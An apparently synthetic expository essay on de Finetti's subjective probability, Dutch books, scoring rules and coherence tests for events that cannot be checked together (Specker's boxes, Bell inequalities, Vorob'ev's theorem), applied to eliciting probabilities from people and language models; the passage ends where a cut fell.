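# Testing elicited probabilities for coherence when no joint distribution exists

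## Probability as a betting price: de Finetti's account

A person's probability judgements are coherent when no set of bets priced at those probabilities would be certain to lose that person money. The idea belongs to the subjective theory of probability, which Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed independently in the late 1920s. Both had human judgements in mind, but researchers now apply the same check to the probabilities that language models state, partly because it doesn't require knowing which of the events will happen.

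The usual check is to search for a joint distribution, a single assignment of probabilities to every combination of outcomes, that yields all the stated probabilities. For a finite list of events that someone could check together, this test always agrees with a search for a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The two tests can disagree when nobody could establish all the events together, and the search for a joint distribution is harder to interpret when the probabilities come from different settings. How to proceed in these cases depends on why the tests agree in the ordinary case.

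De Finetti (1906–1985) was a mathematician who also worked in insurance. *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability* (Elliot, 2019) explains that he started from the feeling of uncertainty, which he thought people know well and mathematics should model. He rejected every account that treats probability as a feature of the world, including the one that defines an event's probability as its limiting frequency in an endless run of similar trials. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), he objected to this definition with an example from insurance. Suppose that infant mortality in some country keeps falling toward zero. The limiting frequency of deaths is then zero, but mortality may stay high for years, and no insurer can ignore it. De Finetti still treated observed frequencies as evidence that helps a person settle on a degree of belief, though he denied that the belief is about those frequencies.

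### Events, joint distributions and marginals

An event is a statement that will turn out true or false and on which two people can settle a bet. It concerns a single case, such as rain in London tomorrow, and not rain in London generally. Let A be "it rains in London tomorrow" and B "the 8.15 train is late tomorrow". Someone's opinion about the pair might look like this:

| | B: train late | not B: train on time | Total |
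|---|---|---|---|
| A: rain | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| not A: no rain | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

The four inner cells are the joint distribution. None of them is negative, and they add up to 1. The totals are the marginals, so 0.60 is the probability of rain, whatever the train does. A joint distribution determines its marginals, but different joint distributions can have the same marginals. For example, the cells 0.24, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.24 would give the same totals, but they describe a person who thinks that rain has no bearing on the train.

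A tester starts with the stated numbers and checks whether any table of joint probabilities would produce them. If a person gives 0.60 to rain, 0.40 to a late train and 0.45 to both together, no table would, because the cell for "no rain, train late" would have to hold −0.05. Most writers on subjective probability assume that a person's coherent beliefs fit into one such table. The philosopher Joseph Berkovitz (2012) contests this assumption in *The World According to de Finetti*, arguing that de Finetti himself accepted it only for events that people could in principle verify together.

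De Finetti also refused to regard any table as final, because another event can always split the existing ones further. A third event C, for example, would turn the four cells into eight. A list of numbers is therefore coherent only with respect to the events on the list.

### The price of a ticket

De Finetti first measured belief by betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if event E occurs and nothing otherwise. A person's probability for E is the price q, in dollars, at which that person is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If the ticket pays S dollars instead, its price is qS. The person's net result is S(1 − q) if E occurs and −qS if it does not, where a negative S means that the person has sold the ticket instead of buying it.

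The person must not know in advance which side of the bet they will be on. Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, describes the scheme as an experiment in which Mr B names q before Ms A, a psychologist, chooses the stake S, including its sign. Mr B would name a low price if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Gillies compares him to a share dealer, who will quote a little under the true valuation if the customer says they want to sell, but has to quote the valuation itself without knowing which way the customer wants to trade.

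The size of the stake also causes trouble. A £500 bet on tomorrow's weather threatens someone with only £500 in savings, so the price they name may not reflect their degree of belief. Ramsey pointed to the opposite problem, that people will not think hard about trivial stakes, and preferred to measure stakes in units of utility. Gillies doubts that anyone can measure utility well enough for that, and thinks that for most people there is a sum they would take seriously but could afford to lose. De Finetti evidently found such a sum when he had his students name prices on Italian football matches. He invited the porter to join in, and the porter nearly always did best.

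### How incoherent prices lose money

Suppose a person gives probability 0.6 to A and 0.5 to not A. They should then be willing to buy a ticket on each at those prices, for 1.10 in total. Exactly one of the tickets will pay, and it will pay 1, so the person loses 0.10 whether or not A happens. If the prices were 0.6 and 0.3 instead, a bettor could buy both tickets from the person for 0.90 and collect 1. The person avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

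The same reasoning gives the addition rule. Let E be "the home side wins" and F "the match is a draw". These cannot both happen. Now compare two holdings: a ticket on E together with a ticket on F, and a single ticket on "E or F". After a home win each holding pays 1, after a draw each pays 1, and after an away win neither pays anything. Since the holdings pay the same in every case, the prices have to satisfy

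P(E or F) = P(E) + P(F).

Someone who prices the separate tickets at 0.4 and 0.3 but the combined one at 0.6 will buy the first two for 0.7 and sell the third for 0.6. The payouts cancel whatever the result, so the person loses 0.10. If the combined ticket is instead priced above the sum of the other two, the person will sell the separate tickets and buy the combined one, again losing the difference. The rule about A and not A is a special case, because a ticket on "A or not A" is certain to pay 1 and so is worth 1.

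The person considers each of these bets fair, but together they guarantee a loss. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the loss follows only if the parties make and settle the bets. A person who declines to bet loses nothing, and an incoherent person who took the other side of every bet would be sure to gain. Hájek has used that symmetry to argue that the possibility of loss cannot by itself show that incoherence is irrational. This hardly matters to a tester, because prices that guarantee one side a gain are inconsistent whichever side profits, and the size of the gain gives some idea of how inconsistent they are.

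### The squared-error penalty

De Finetti's second scheme has no tickets and no opponent. A person states numbers d₁, …, dₙ for events E₁, …, Eₙ. Write Eᵢ = 1 if the event occurs and Eᵢ = 0 if it does not. The person then pays

L = Σ ((Eᵢ − dᵢ)/kᵢ)²,

where the constants kᵢ, fixed beforehand, set how much each event counts. With all of them equal to 1, a person who stated 0.6 for rain pays 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry.

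The square is there because it rewards candour. If a person's real degree of belief is p and they state d, the penalty they expect is

p(1 − d)² + (1 − p)d² = (d − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on d, and the first is zero only when d = p. Someone who believes 0.6 and reports it expects a penalty of 0.24; reporting 0.9 instead raises the expected penalty to 0.33.

Incoherence shows up here as waste. Take the pair (0.6, 0.5) for A and not A again, and compare it with the pair (0.55, 0.45):

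| Stated numbers for A and not A | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second pair has a lower penalty than the first whatever the weather. One list of numbers *dominates* another when its penalty is lower in every possible outcome. In the penalty scheme, a list is coherent if no other list dominates it.

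De Finetti came to prefer scoring rules chiefly because a bet involves an opponent. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, explains his worry that when a bet has two parties, either may try to profit from knowing more or being shrewder, which gives the person stating a probability a reason to misreport it. For example, if Mr B's probability for a home win is 0.6, but he has noticed that Ms A supports the home side and will surely want to buy the bet, he will say 0.7. By 1981 de Finetti was writing that betting "does not pertain to probability but to the Theory of Games", and that he had brought scoring rules into his experiments for this reason. He also hoped that they would improve psychological studies of how people judge probabilities.

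The penalty method needs no opponent, but it still depends on money. The argument for candour assumes that the person wants to minimise the expected penalty and that twice the penalty is twice as bad, and de Finetti chose the constants kᵢ to make the second assumption hold. Berkovitz mentions a further problem in a footnote, which deserves more notice in this setting because the penalty can hide incoherence. If someone's actual degrees of belief are 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not A, and they use these to work out what to state, the expected penalty for the number on A is 0.6(1 − d)² + 0.5d². This is smallest at d = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. For not A the best statement is about 0.455, so the two numbers add up to 1. A person who responds perfectly to the penalty will thus report coherent numbers and conceal incoherent beliefs, and Berkovitz holds that betting is no better at measuring such beliefs.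 A tester looking for incoherence needs the numbers people give before they have a reason to adjust them.

### The coherence theorem

For finitely many events that people could check together, the two schemes pick out exactly the same lists of numbers. Given stated numbers d₁, …, dₙ for events E₁, …, Eₙ, the following conditions hold together or fail together:

- No choice of stakes S₁, …, Sₙ leaves the person with a loss in every possible case.
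- No rival list of numbers has a lower penalty in every possible case.
- Some joint distribution gives each event Eᵢ the probability dᵢ.

If a joint distribution fits the stated numbers dᵢ, the person cannot be made to lose in every case, and no rival list can have a lower penalty in every case. The person's average winnings, with each possible case weighted by its probability, are Σ Sᵢ(P(Eᵢ) − dᵢ). This is zero because P(Eᵢ) = dᵢ, so the winnings cannot be negative in every case. The average penalty for a rival list with numbers d′ᵢ exceeds the average for the stated list by Σ ((d′ᵢ − dᵢ)/kᵢ)², so the rival list must have a higher penalty in at least one case.

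The converse takes a little geometry. Write each possible case as a list of ones and zeros and treat it as a point in space. With A and not A there are just two points, (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for no rain. A joint distribution is a way of mixing the points, so the lists that some joint distribution fits are the mixtures, here the line segment between the two points. The list (0.6, 0.5) lies off the segment. Its nearest neighbour on the segment is (0.55, 0.45), which is closer to both ends, and that is why its penalty was lower in both cases. The gap between the two lists, 0.05 on each event, also supplies the stakes: if the person buys tickets with those stakes on A and on not A, they lose 0.005 whatever the weather, which is precisely the difference between the penalties. With more events there are more points and more dimensions, but a list outside the mixtures always has a nearest mixture,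 and the construction goes through. (Unequal constants kᵢ only stretch the axes.)

Elliot separates this theorem from the argument that philosophers base on it. According to the theorem, betting prices are probabilities if they don't expose the bettor to a sure loss. To conclude that a person's *beliefs* ought to be probabilities, philosophers also need to link beliefs to prices, and nearly all of the controversy concerns that link.

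### Bets that are called off

The conditional probability of B given A is the price of a ticket on B when both parties agree to cancel the sale and refund the price if A does not occur. Ramsey remarked that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century. In the penalty scheme, a person who states d as this probability pays a penalty of A(B − d)², where A and B are 1 or 0 as before, so the person pays nothing if A does not occur.

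The familiar multiplication rule,

P(A and B) = P(B given A) × P(A),

then follows from coherence. Suppose that a person prices rain at 0.6 and a late train given rain at 0.5, but prices "rain and a late train" at 0.4 where the rule gives 0.3. Following the recipe in Gillies's proof, a bettor sells the person one ticket on "A and B" and buys from the person one called-off ticket on B given A, along with half a ticket on A. The person's account looks like this:

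| | Rain, train late | Rain, train on time | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "A and B" for 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Sells "B given A" for 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Sells half a ticket on A for 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Net result | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The loss is 0.1, the difference between 0.4 and 0.3. If the person had priced the conjunction too low, the bettor would have reversed all three trades.

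Most textbooks follow the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and define the conditional probability as the ratio P(A and B)/P(A). De Finetti instead proves that coherent prices satisfy this equation, even if the person naming them never thought of ratios. A tester can therefore ask the subject for the conditional probability separately, and the answer may not fit the other two. Under the ratio definition, the tester would compute it from those two answers and have nothing to check. De Finetti also held that every probability is conditional, since each depends on what the person knows at the time.

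### Whether betting defines belief or measures it

De Finetti wrote that probability needs an "operational" definition. He took the word from physics, where Ernst Mach, Albert Einstein and Percy Bridgman had wanted to tie each concept to observations someone could in principle make. On the usual reading, he meant it strictly, so that having a degree of belief of 0.6 in rain is simply being disposed to buy or sell, at a price of 0.6, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this the betting interpretation and class it as operationalism, as does Gillies, who largely accepts it.

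Berkovitz thinks that the usual reading, on which the betting price constitutes the belief, is wrong, and that de Finetti saw the bet as an instrument, like a voltmeter, for measuring a belief that already exists. His best evidence is de Finetti's worry that people's attitudes to money, or their suspicions about the other party, would distort the price. If the price constituted the belief, there would be nothing to distort. De Finetti also switched from tickets to penalties, which on the usual reading should have changed the meaning of "probability", but nothing in his writings suggests that he thought it had. His mid-career phrasing also fits Berkovitz's reading. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, de Finetti (1951) introduces bets "for the measurement of the degree of belief" that a given individual feels.

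Not all of the textual evidence supports Berkovitz's reading. He concedes that de Finetti could be careless, and in one passage of the *Theory of Probability* de Finetti says that the value a person reveals by the scheme is, "by definition", that person's probability. A harder difficulty comes from Berkovitz's own objection to a compromise view, on which betting measures a rough ranking of beliefs and also defines the exact numbers. He observes that people have often given no thought to an event before someone asks them to bet on it, and that the invitation to bet is what sets them thinking. That seems right, but it is a problem for his own view as well, because if the question produces the belief, it is not obvious what the price was measuring.

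Even so, the measurement reading, on which betting measures belief rather than defines it, is the better account of the later de Finetti and more useful for testing. Suppose the same person gives rain a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.5 under another. If betting defines belief, the person's belief changed and neither report can be mistaken. The measurement reading also allows that one of the wordings measured the belief badly.

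### What coherence leaves open

Coherence is a weak condition that does not require accuracy. A person who gives rain 0.01 and no rain 0.99 every morning through a wet November is coherent. Their penalties will be far higher than those of a neighbour who says 0.7 and 0.3, but they would have been lower in a dry November, so the neighbour's probabilities do not give lower penalties in every case.

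Coherence does not require evidence either, and critics have long attacked de Finetti for this. Hájek has written that the approach licenses states of belief that "we would normally call crazy". Berkovitz replies that this mistakes the test for the whole theory. De Finetti also asked people to think through every aspect of a problem and to consider why others judge it differently. He warned against picking a number carelessly because it is "only subjective", and against leaving the choice to a mechanical procedure. The reply is a fair defence of de Finetti, but it does not strengthen the test. He recommended good reasoning but gave no formula for detecting it, so a coherence check will still pass numbers chosen without thought if they are coherent.

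Coherence does not require people to agree with each other either. Two people with the same information may price the same ticket at 0.3 and 0.8 and both be coherent, though a third party could profit by buying from one and selling to the other. De Finetti wrote in 1951 that probability corresponds to "the effective personal belief of anyone" and not to a uniquely rational one. He added that under mild conditions people's opinions converge as their shared experience grows. In the same paper he denied that a person with no opinion should spread probability evenly over the possibilities. He pointed out that not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero degrees.

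Coherence seems too strict, however, when applied to mathematical truths. A mathematical truth holds in every possible case, so a person who prices it below 1 is exposed to a sure loss, even if they cannot tell whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the standard objections, since 0.5 seems a sensible answer from someone who has no idea. A tester who includes such statements is testing the subject's mathematical knowledge as well as whether their probabilities are consistent with each other.

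The coherence condition applies to numbers that a person holds at one time, with one body of information. De Finetti distinguished updating an opinion from revising it. A person updates when they learn that A has occurred and move to the price they had already set for B given A. They revise when they decide that the earlier price was a mistake. De Finetti thought that real people do both. He told his students that "there is nothing of which one cannot repent", and he saw nothing incoherent in revising an opinion.

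## When the events cannot be checked together

The coherence theorem covers events that people could check together. If nobody could ever check them all, some bets on them might be impossible to settle, and the lack of a joint distribution that fits the probabilities would not show that anyone stood to lose.

Writers use "no joint distribution" for three different situations. Sometimes the events are not *jointly verifiable*, so nobody could establish the truth of all of them and settle bets on their combinations. Sometimes the events are easy to check but no joint distribution fits the probabilities, as when someone gave 0.60 to rain, 0.40 to a late train and 0.45 to both together. And sometimes the probabilities come from different contexts. A context is the full set of circumstances in which a person or a model answers a question, including the wording, the surrounding text and the other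 questions asked with it. If a model answers questions about A and B in one conversation and about B and C in another, nobody has seen its answers about A and C together, so the tester has to construct any joint distribution for all three answers.

| Situation | What is missing | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check the events together | A fact that would settle a bet on all of them | Search for a sure loss within each group of events that someone could check together |
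| The events are checkable but the numbers do not fit | A table of joint probabilities with the stated totals | Search for a sure loss across all the events at once |
| The answers come from different contexts | An occasion on which the answers occurred together | For stated probabilities, separate the effect of the context from any sure loss within a context. For yes-or-no answers, allow for changes in each answer's frequency between contexts, then look for a remaining mismatch |

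### Three boxes

In 1960 the mathematician Ernst Specker invented a parable in which checking some events rules out checking the rest. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) reprints and analyses it. An Assyrian seer who thinks his daughter too young to marry sets her suitors a task. Three closed boxes stand on a table, each with or without a gem inside, and the suitor has to predict which are full. At least two of his three predictions are bound to be the same, and the seer orders him to open two boxes for which he made the same prediction. One always turns out to be full and the other empty. A suitor who guesses at random should succeed one time in four, but none ever does. The daughter, who likes one of the suitors, then opens two boxes for which he predicted different contents. Both predictions are right, but when she tries the third box, it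 will not open.

Suppose that an onlooker finds the trick good but not perfect. For each pair of boxes, the onlooker gives probability 0.8 to finding one full and the other empty, and considers each box as likely to be full as empty. The onlooker's opinion about boxes 1 and 2 is then:

| | Box 2 full | Box 2 empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 full | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Box 1 empty | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
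| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The tables for the other two pairs look the same. Each of the three is a proper joint distribution, and any two give the same probabilities for the box they share.

If the boxes were ordinary ones that anybody could open, the onlooker would be in trouble. A bettor could sell the onlooker a ticket on each of the statements "boxes 1 and 2 differ", "boxes 1 and 3 differ" and "boxes 2 and 3 differ", for 2.40 in total. But three boxes with two possible states cannot all differ from one another:

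| Contents of the boxes | Pairs that differ | Tickets pay | Onlooker's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All full or all empty | None | 0 | −2.40 |
| One box unlike the other two | Two | 2 | −0.40 |

The onlooker loses at least 0.40. By the coherence theorem, no joint distribution can fit the three tables, and trying to write one down shows where it fails. Let t be the probability that all three boxes are full. Each pair is full with probability 0.1, so "only boxes 1 and 2 are full" gets 0.1 − t, and likewise for the other pairs. Each box is full with probability 0.5, so "only box 1 is full" gets 0.3 + t. That leaves −0.2 − t for "all three are empty", which is negative whatever t is. (Some theorists accept such negative entries as a way of describing the failure.)

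Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, used the same method to find exactly when three two-valued quantities have a joint distribution, provided that each takes its two values equally often. Let r₁₂ be the probability that boxes 1 and 2 match minus the probability that they differ, and define r₁₃ and r₂₃ in the same way. A joint distribution exists if and only if

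−1 ≤ r₁₂ + r₁₃ + r₂₃ ≤ 1 + 2 min(r₁₂, r₁₃, r₂₃).

Each of the onlooker's values is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so their sum is −1.8, which is below −1. If the probability of differing were 2/3 for each pair, the sum would be exactly −1, just high enough for a joint distribution to exist. A different mistake violates the upper limit. Someone who gives probability 0.9 to boxes 1 and 2 matching, and 0.9 to boxes 2 and 3 matching, cannot coherently give only 0.5 to boxes 1 and 3 matching.

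Under the seer's rule, a suitor may open only two boxes, so the tickets must become called-off bets, each refunded unless both boxes in its pair are opened. If the suitor opens boxes 1 and 2, the onlooker gains 0.20 or loses 0.80 on the ticket for that pair and gets the money back on the other two. The onlooker no longer faces a sure loss, though none of the onlooker's probabilities has changed.

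The refund is essential. Without it, a ticket on an unopened pair would lose, and the onlooker would pay 2.40 and collect at most 1. But the tickets would then be on different events. A ticket on boxes 1 and 2, for example, would be a bet that the suitor opens both *and* finds that they differ. Only one of the three such events can happen, so their prices must not add up to more than 1. A tester who asks for the probability that two boxes differ therefore has to say what happens to the bet if nobody opens both.

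### Berkovitz on verifiability

De Finetti saw the problem. In the *Theory of Probability* he wrote that if A and B are events but nobody can observe both, then their product AB, the conjunction, is not an event. Berkovitz builds a reading of the whole theory on this remark. On his reading, the usual coherence conditions bind only degrees of belief in jointly verifiable events. Take the inequality

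P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ 1,

whose left side is the probability that at least one of the events occurs. It applies if someone could check A and B together. Otherwise "A and B" has no probability, and A and B can each have any price from 0 to 1.

Berkovitz thinks that de Finetti's own theory explains his view better than the more obvious influence of positivism, which tied the meaning of a statement to possible observations. Nobody can ever settle a bet on an unverifiable event, so such a bet cannot be part of a Dutch book. The squared-error penalty has the same problem. One can write down the formula with E equal to 1 or 0, but if nobody will learn which it is, nobody will learn the penalty either. De Finetti valued probabilities only as guides to decisions and denied that any are correct, so on his views, bets and penalties whose results nobody will ever learn give no reason to be coherent.

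Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, reach a similar position from de Finetti's requirement that people fix in advance the circumstances that would verify or disprove an event. They conclude that a bet makes sense only if the parties don't yet know the answer but will be able to find it out. They give probability 0 to a statement whose truth nobody will ever be able to find out, whereas Berkovitz gives it no probability. Probability 0 would suit a ticket without a refund, since such a ticket never pays. Giving no probability suits the called-off bet and is the better model for a tester, because a price of 0 would look like confident disbelief.

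Berkovitz describes two ways to represent the beliefs of someone who follows de Finetti. One is a single large space with gaps, where each statement is paired with an observation that would verify it, such as "box 1 holds a gem" with "someone opens box 1". The pair is true if the person looks and finds a gem, false if they look and find none, and indeterminate if they don't look, just as a called-off bet ends in a win, a loss or a refund. The space includes statements about two boxes, but a statement that all three boxes are full can never be true or false under the seer's rule, so it has no probability.

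The alternative is a set of small spaces, each containing only events that someone could check together. The onlooker's beliefs then consist only of the three pair tables. The small spaces use ordinary two-valued logic, which de Finetti preferred. He worried that a third truth value would suggest "mysterious concepts which transcend ordinary logic".

With small spaces, the same event can turn up in more than one of them, and it is not obvious that it must have the same probability each time. Suppose that the onlooker gives "box 1 holds a gem" a probability of 0.6 in the table for boxes 1 and 2, but 0.4 in the table for boxes 1 and 3. A bettor sells the onlooker a ticket at 0.6 and buys one back at 0.4. Whether this guarantees a profit depends on the condition attached to each ticket:

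| Condition on the tickets | What happens | Gem in box 1 | No gem in box 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes the check | Suitor opens boxes 1 and 2 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Someone makes the check | Suitor opens boxes 1 and 3 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| The check is possible in principle | Both tickets stand | −0.20 | −0.20 |

If each ticket counts only when someone opens the relevant pair, at most one ticket takes effect. The onlooker may then win or lose, so having two probabilities for one event is coherent. If each ticket counts as long as someone *could* open the pair, both take effect. Their payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps 0.20 without opening anything.

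Berkovitz prefers the condition that the check is possible in principle, and thinks de Finetti seems to have had it in mind. Requiring someone to make the check would deny probabilities to many ordinary events that nobody observes, and would let an event's probability change with the method of observing it. Under Berkovitz's condition, though, all three of the onlooker's tickets on "these boxes differ" would stand at once, because someone could open any of the three pairs. If every box has fixed contents, at most two of the tickets can win, and the loss of 0.40 could return. Berkovitz can answer that there is no Dutch book because the parties could never establish which tickets had won.

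That answer protects the onlooker from a bettor, but hardly from criticism. A person who believes that the gems stay where they are has made a mistake in giving 0.8 to all three pairs, whether or not a bettor can profit from it. The numbers make sense if the onlooker believes that the choice of boxes affects what the suitor finds. Liang and his co-authors mention a hidden mechanism under the table that would let the seer move the gems, though they doubt that Specker had one in mind. For an onlooker who suspects such a mechanism, the three numbers are probabilities for three different experiments, and the tickets should depend on which one takes place.

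In quantum physics, one can go further and deny that the unopened boxes have contents. This view is respectable for electrons, though it would be strange for gems. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky took it in *Quantum mechanics as a theory of probability*, where he restricted facts to what someone can unambiguously record. He argued that deriving the usual inequalities requires assuming a simultaneous fact about incompatible measurements.

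### One patient and two treatments

Events that nobody can check together are common outside physics. Suppose a patient with a back injury can have either surgery or physiotherapy. The doctor gives a probability of 0.7 to recovery within three months of surgery, and 0.6 to recovery within three months of physiotherapy. Each number is the price of a called-off ticket. But nobody can observe both outcomes, because the patient cannot go back to the day of the decision and try the other treatment.

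Suppose a doctor gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and gives 0.2 to both occurring. If the outcomes could be checked together, this would be incoherent, because the probability of both would have to be at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. But they cannot be checked together, so nobody could settle a bet on both, and a bettor could not exploit the 0.2. On de Finetti's account, the 0.2 is not a probability, and a tester should not count it as a sign of incoherence.

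The usual rules still apply within each treatment. If the doctor also gives 0.4 to *not* recovering after surgery, a bettor can sell the doctor both surgery tickets for 1.10. The doctor loses 0.10 if the operation goes ahead and gets a refund if it does not, with no chance of a gain. A tester can look for such losses separately in each group of outcomes that someone could observe together.

A clinical trial can estimate the recovery rate under each treatment by giving one to half the patients and the other to the rest, but each patient still provides only one of the two outcomes. The two rates therefore come from different samples, and such rates may violate the ordinary constraints on frequencies.

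### Boole's conditions

In the nineteenth century, long before de Finetti, the logician George Boole asked which sets of relative frequencies are possible. The frequencies of logically connected events have to satisfy certain equations and inequalities, which he called "conditions of possible experience". *The Measurement Problem Is a Feature, Not a Bug* (2023) gives Pitowsky's example of rain in Paris, rain in Madrid and rain in both, where the third cannot be more frequent than either of the others. Boole held that data violating such a condition "cannot have resulted from an actual observation".

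*Spooky Action at No Distance* (2016) illustrates the conditions with an urn in which 60% of the balls are wooden, 75% are red and 32% are both. No sample of 100 balls can have these proportions, because 60 + 75 − 32 = 103 of them would have to be wooden or red.

The contradiction depends on counting everything in one sample. Pitowsky pointed out, in a passage that Berkovitz quotes, that frequencies from a single sample can never violate any of Boole's conditions, because a violation would be a logical contradiction, whereas frequencies from several samples can. Suppose one person draws 100 balls and counts 60 wooden ones, another draws 100 and counts 75 red ones, and a third draws 100 and counts 32 that are both. These results violate one of the conditions, but they are possible. The samples may differ by chance, someone may have changed the contents of the urn between draws, or handling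 the balls may affect their colour. The violation shows only that some assumption connecting the samples is false.

Luck explains small violations in small samples, but becomes less plausible as the samples grow. It cannot explain the quantum case, where frequencies of microscopic events from distinct samples often violate the conditions systematically, as Pitowsky observes in a passage that opens *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020).

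In *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*, Abramsky (2020) gives a simple rule that produces conditions like Boole's. If at most K statements on a list can be true together, their probabilities cannot add up to more than K. The same limit applies to bets, because a person who buys a ticket on every statement can collect at most K. For the boxes, K is 2 and the probabilities add up to 2.4. For the urn, at most two of the statements "wooden", "red" and "not both wooden and red" can be true of any ball, but their frequencies are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.68, which add up to 2.03.

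Abramsky also reports a result he obtained with Lucien Hardy. If a statement may appear on the list more than once, every inequality needed to decide whether a joint distribution exists is equivalent to an instance of the rule. So whenever the probabilities fit no joint distribution, a tester can in principle find a list of statements whose probabilities add up to more than the number of them that can be true together. Finding that list may be hard. Pitowsky proved that deciding whether a joint distribution fits is NP-complete even when the probabilities cover only single events and pairs, so no known method is fast for every large set of events.

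### Fine's theorem and Berkovitz's objection

The best-known violations come from an experiment with pairs of particles. Alice receives one particle and Bob the other. Alice makes one of two measurements, a or a′, and Bob makes one of two, b or b′. Each measurement has two possible results. Neither experimenter can make both of their measurements on the same particle, so only four combinations ever occur. In an example that Abramsky uses, quantum mechanics predicts the following:

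| Combination | Probability that the results agree | Probability that they differ |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0 |
| a and b′ | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| a′ and b | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| a′ and b′ | 1/4 | 3/4 |

At most three of the statements "a agrees with b", "a agrees with b′", "a′ agrees with b" and "a′ differs from b′" can be true together, because the first three imply that a′ agrees with b′. Under any joint distribution for all four results, the probabilities of these statements therefore add up to at most 3. Here they add up to 1 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3.25, so no joint distribution can produce them, even though each measurement gives either result half the time whichever measurement accompanies it. Such limits are called Bell inequalities, after the physicist John Bell, and many experiments have confirmed violations of them.

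The philosopher Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that, for two measurements on each side, a joint distribution of all four results exists exactly when the Bell inequalities hold. The same is true of a *hidden-variables* model, in which properties of each pair of particles fix the result of every measurement in advance. With more measurements, these inequalities are not enough. Suppes and Zanotti (1991) showed in *New Bell-Type Inequalities for N > 4* that many others apply when there are more than four quantities.

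Quantum mechanics already rules out joint distributions for measurements that nobody can make together, so Fine concluded from his theorem that the violations show only that no such distribution exists. He did not think they showed that one particle influences the other at a distance.

Berkovitz accepts the mathematics but objects to the conclusion. Each probability in the experiment depends on which measurements Alice and Bob chose, but Fine's inequality treats all of them as if they belonged to one space. Justifying this requires physical assumptions, including that the hidden state of the particles does not depend on the choice of measurements and that, given this state, the two results are independent of each other. Berkovitz argues that Fine's derivation relies on both, so a violation counts against at least one of them and may be evidence about influences between the particles after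 all.

He adds that a joint distribution which includes the choice of measurements puts no such limit on the results. For example, if a die decides which pair of boxes the suitor opens, with probability 1/3 for each pair, and we record both the pair and what he finds, there are twelve possible records. Those in which the boxes differ have probability 2/15 each, and the others 1/30 each. These twelve numbers form an ordinary joint distribution, in which the boxes differ with probability 0.8 whichever pair he opens. The onlooker's numbers fail to fit a joint distribution only if we drop the record of which pair the suitor opened and assume that "the contents of box 1" means the same thing in every case.

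Berkovitz's objection seems right, and it also applies to tests of people and language models. Finding that answers from several contexts fit no joint distribution does not by itself show that the subject reasoned badly. The subject may have understood the question differently in each context, and telling which happened requires further assumptions about how the contexts affect the answers.

### Vorob'ev's theorem

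The three pair tables give the same probabilities for every box they share, but no single joint distribution yields all three. Abramsky (2020), in *Contextuality*, calls such data locally consistent but globally inconsistent, and compares them with the Penrose tribar, a drawing of a triangle in which each corner looks like a solid object but the whole could not exist. A tester would like to know in advance which groups of questions allow this.

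The mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev proved in 1962 that distributions that agree wherever they overlap are guaranteed to combine into one joint distribution if and only if the groups of questions form no cycle. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) states the result in this form. To check for a cycle, one ignores any group contained in another, then removes a question that belongs to only one remaining group, and repeats both steps. If this eventually removes every question, there is no cycle.

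Suppose that the seer allows suitors to open boxes 1 and 2, or boxes 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. Box 3 belongs to only one pair, so it can go, and then the others can too. The two tables must therefore combine, and one joint distribution that fits them is

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁, x₂) × P(x₂, x₃) / P(x₂),

where each x is "full" or "empty". With the onlooker's numbers, boxes 1 and 3 differ with probability 0.32 under this distribution, which causes no conflict because nobody has stated a number for that pair. Atserias and Kolaitis show that, of all the distributions that fit two such tables, this one has the greatest entropy. Roughly speaking, it adds no connection between boxes 1 and 3 beyond what the tables require.

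Once the seer allows the third pair, every box belongs to two pairs, so the removal cannot begin. Alice and Bob's measurements also form a cycle, from a to b to a′ to b′ and back to a. A cycle makes failure possible but not certain. The onlooker's tables would have combined into a joint distribution if the probability of differing had been 0.6. Three pairs do not form a cycle if another context contains all three questions, because the pairs then lie inside that context.

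If the groups of questions form no cycle, the only possible mismatch between groups is that two of them have different answers to a question they share, which a direct comparison will reveal. To find a mismatch that remains when all the shared answers agree, a tester has to arrange the questions in a cycle.

### Separate sessions with a language model

Testers often question a language model in separate sessions, because an answer that stays in the conversation may influence the next one. No single session contains all the answers, a situation rather like the seer's rule. *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) makes a similar argument about people's tendency to rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, which breaks one of Boole's conditions. The paper suggests that these conditions may not constrain psychology, because researchers often cannot make several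 measurements on the same sample.

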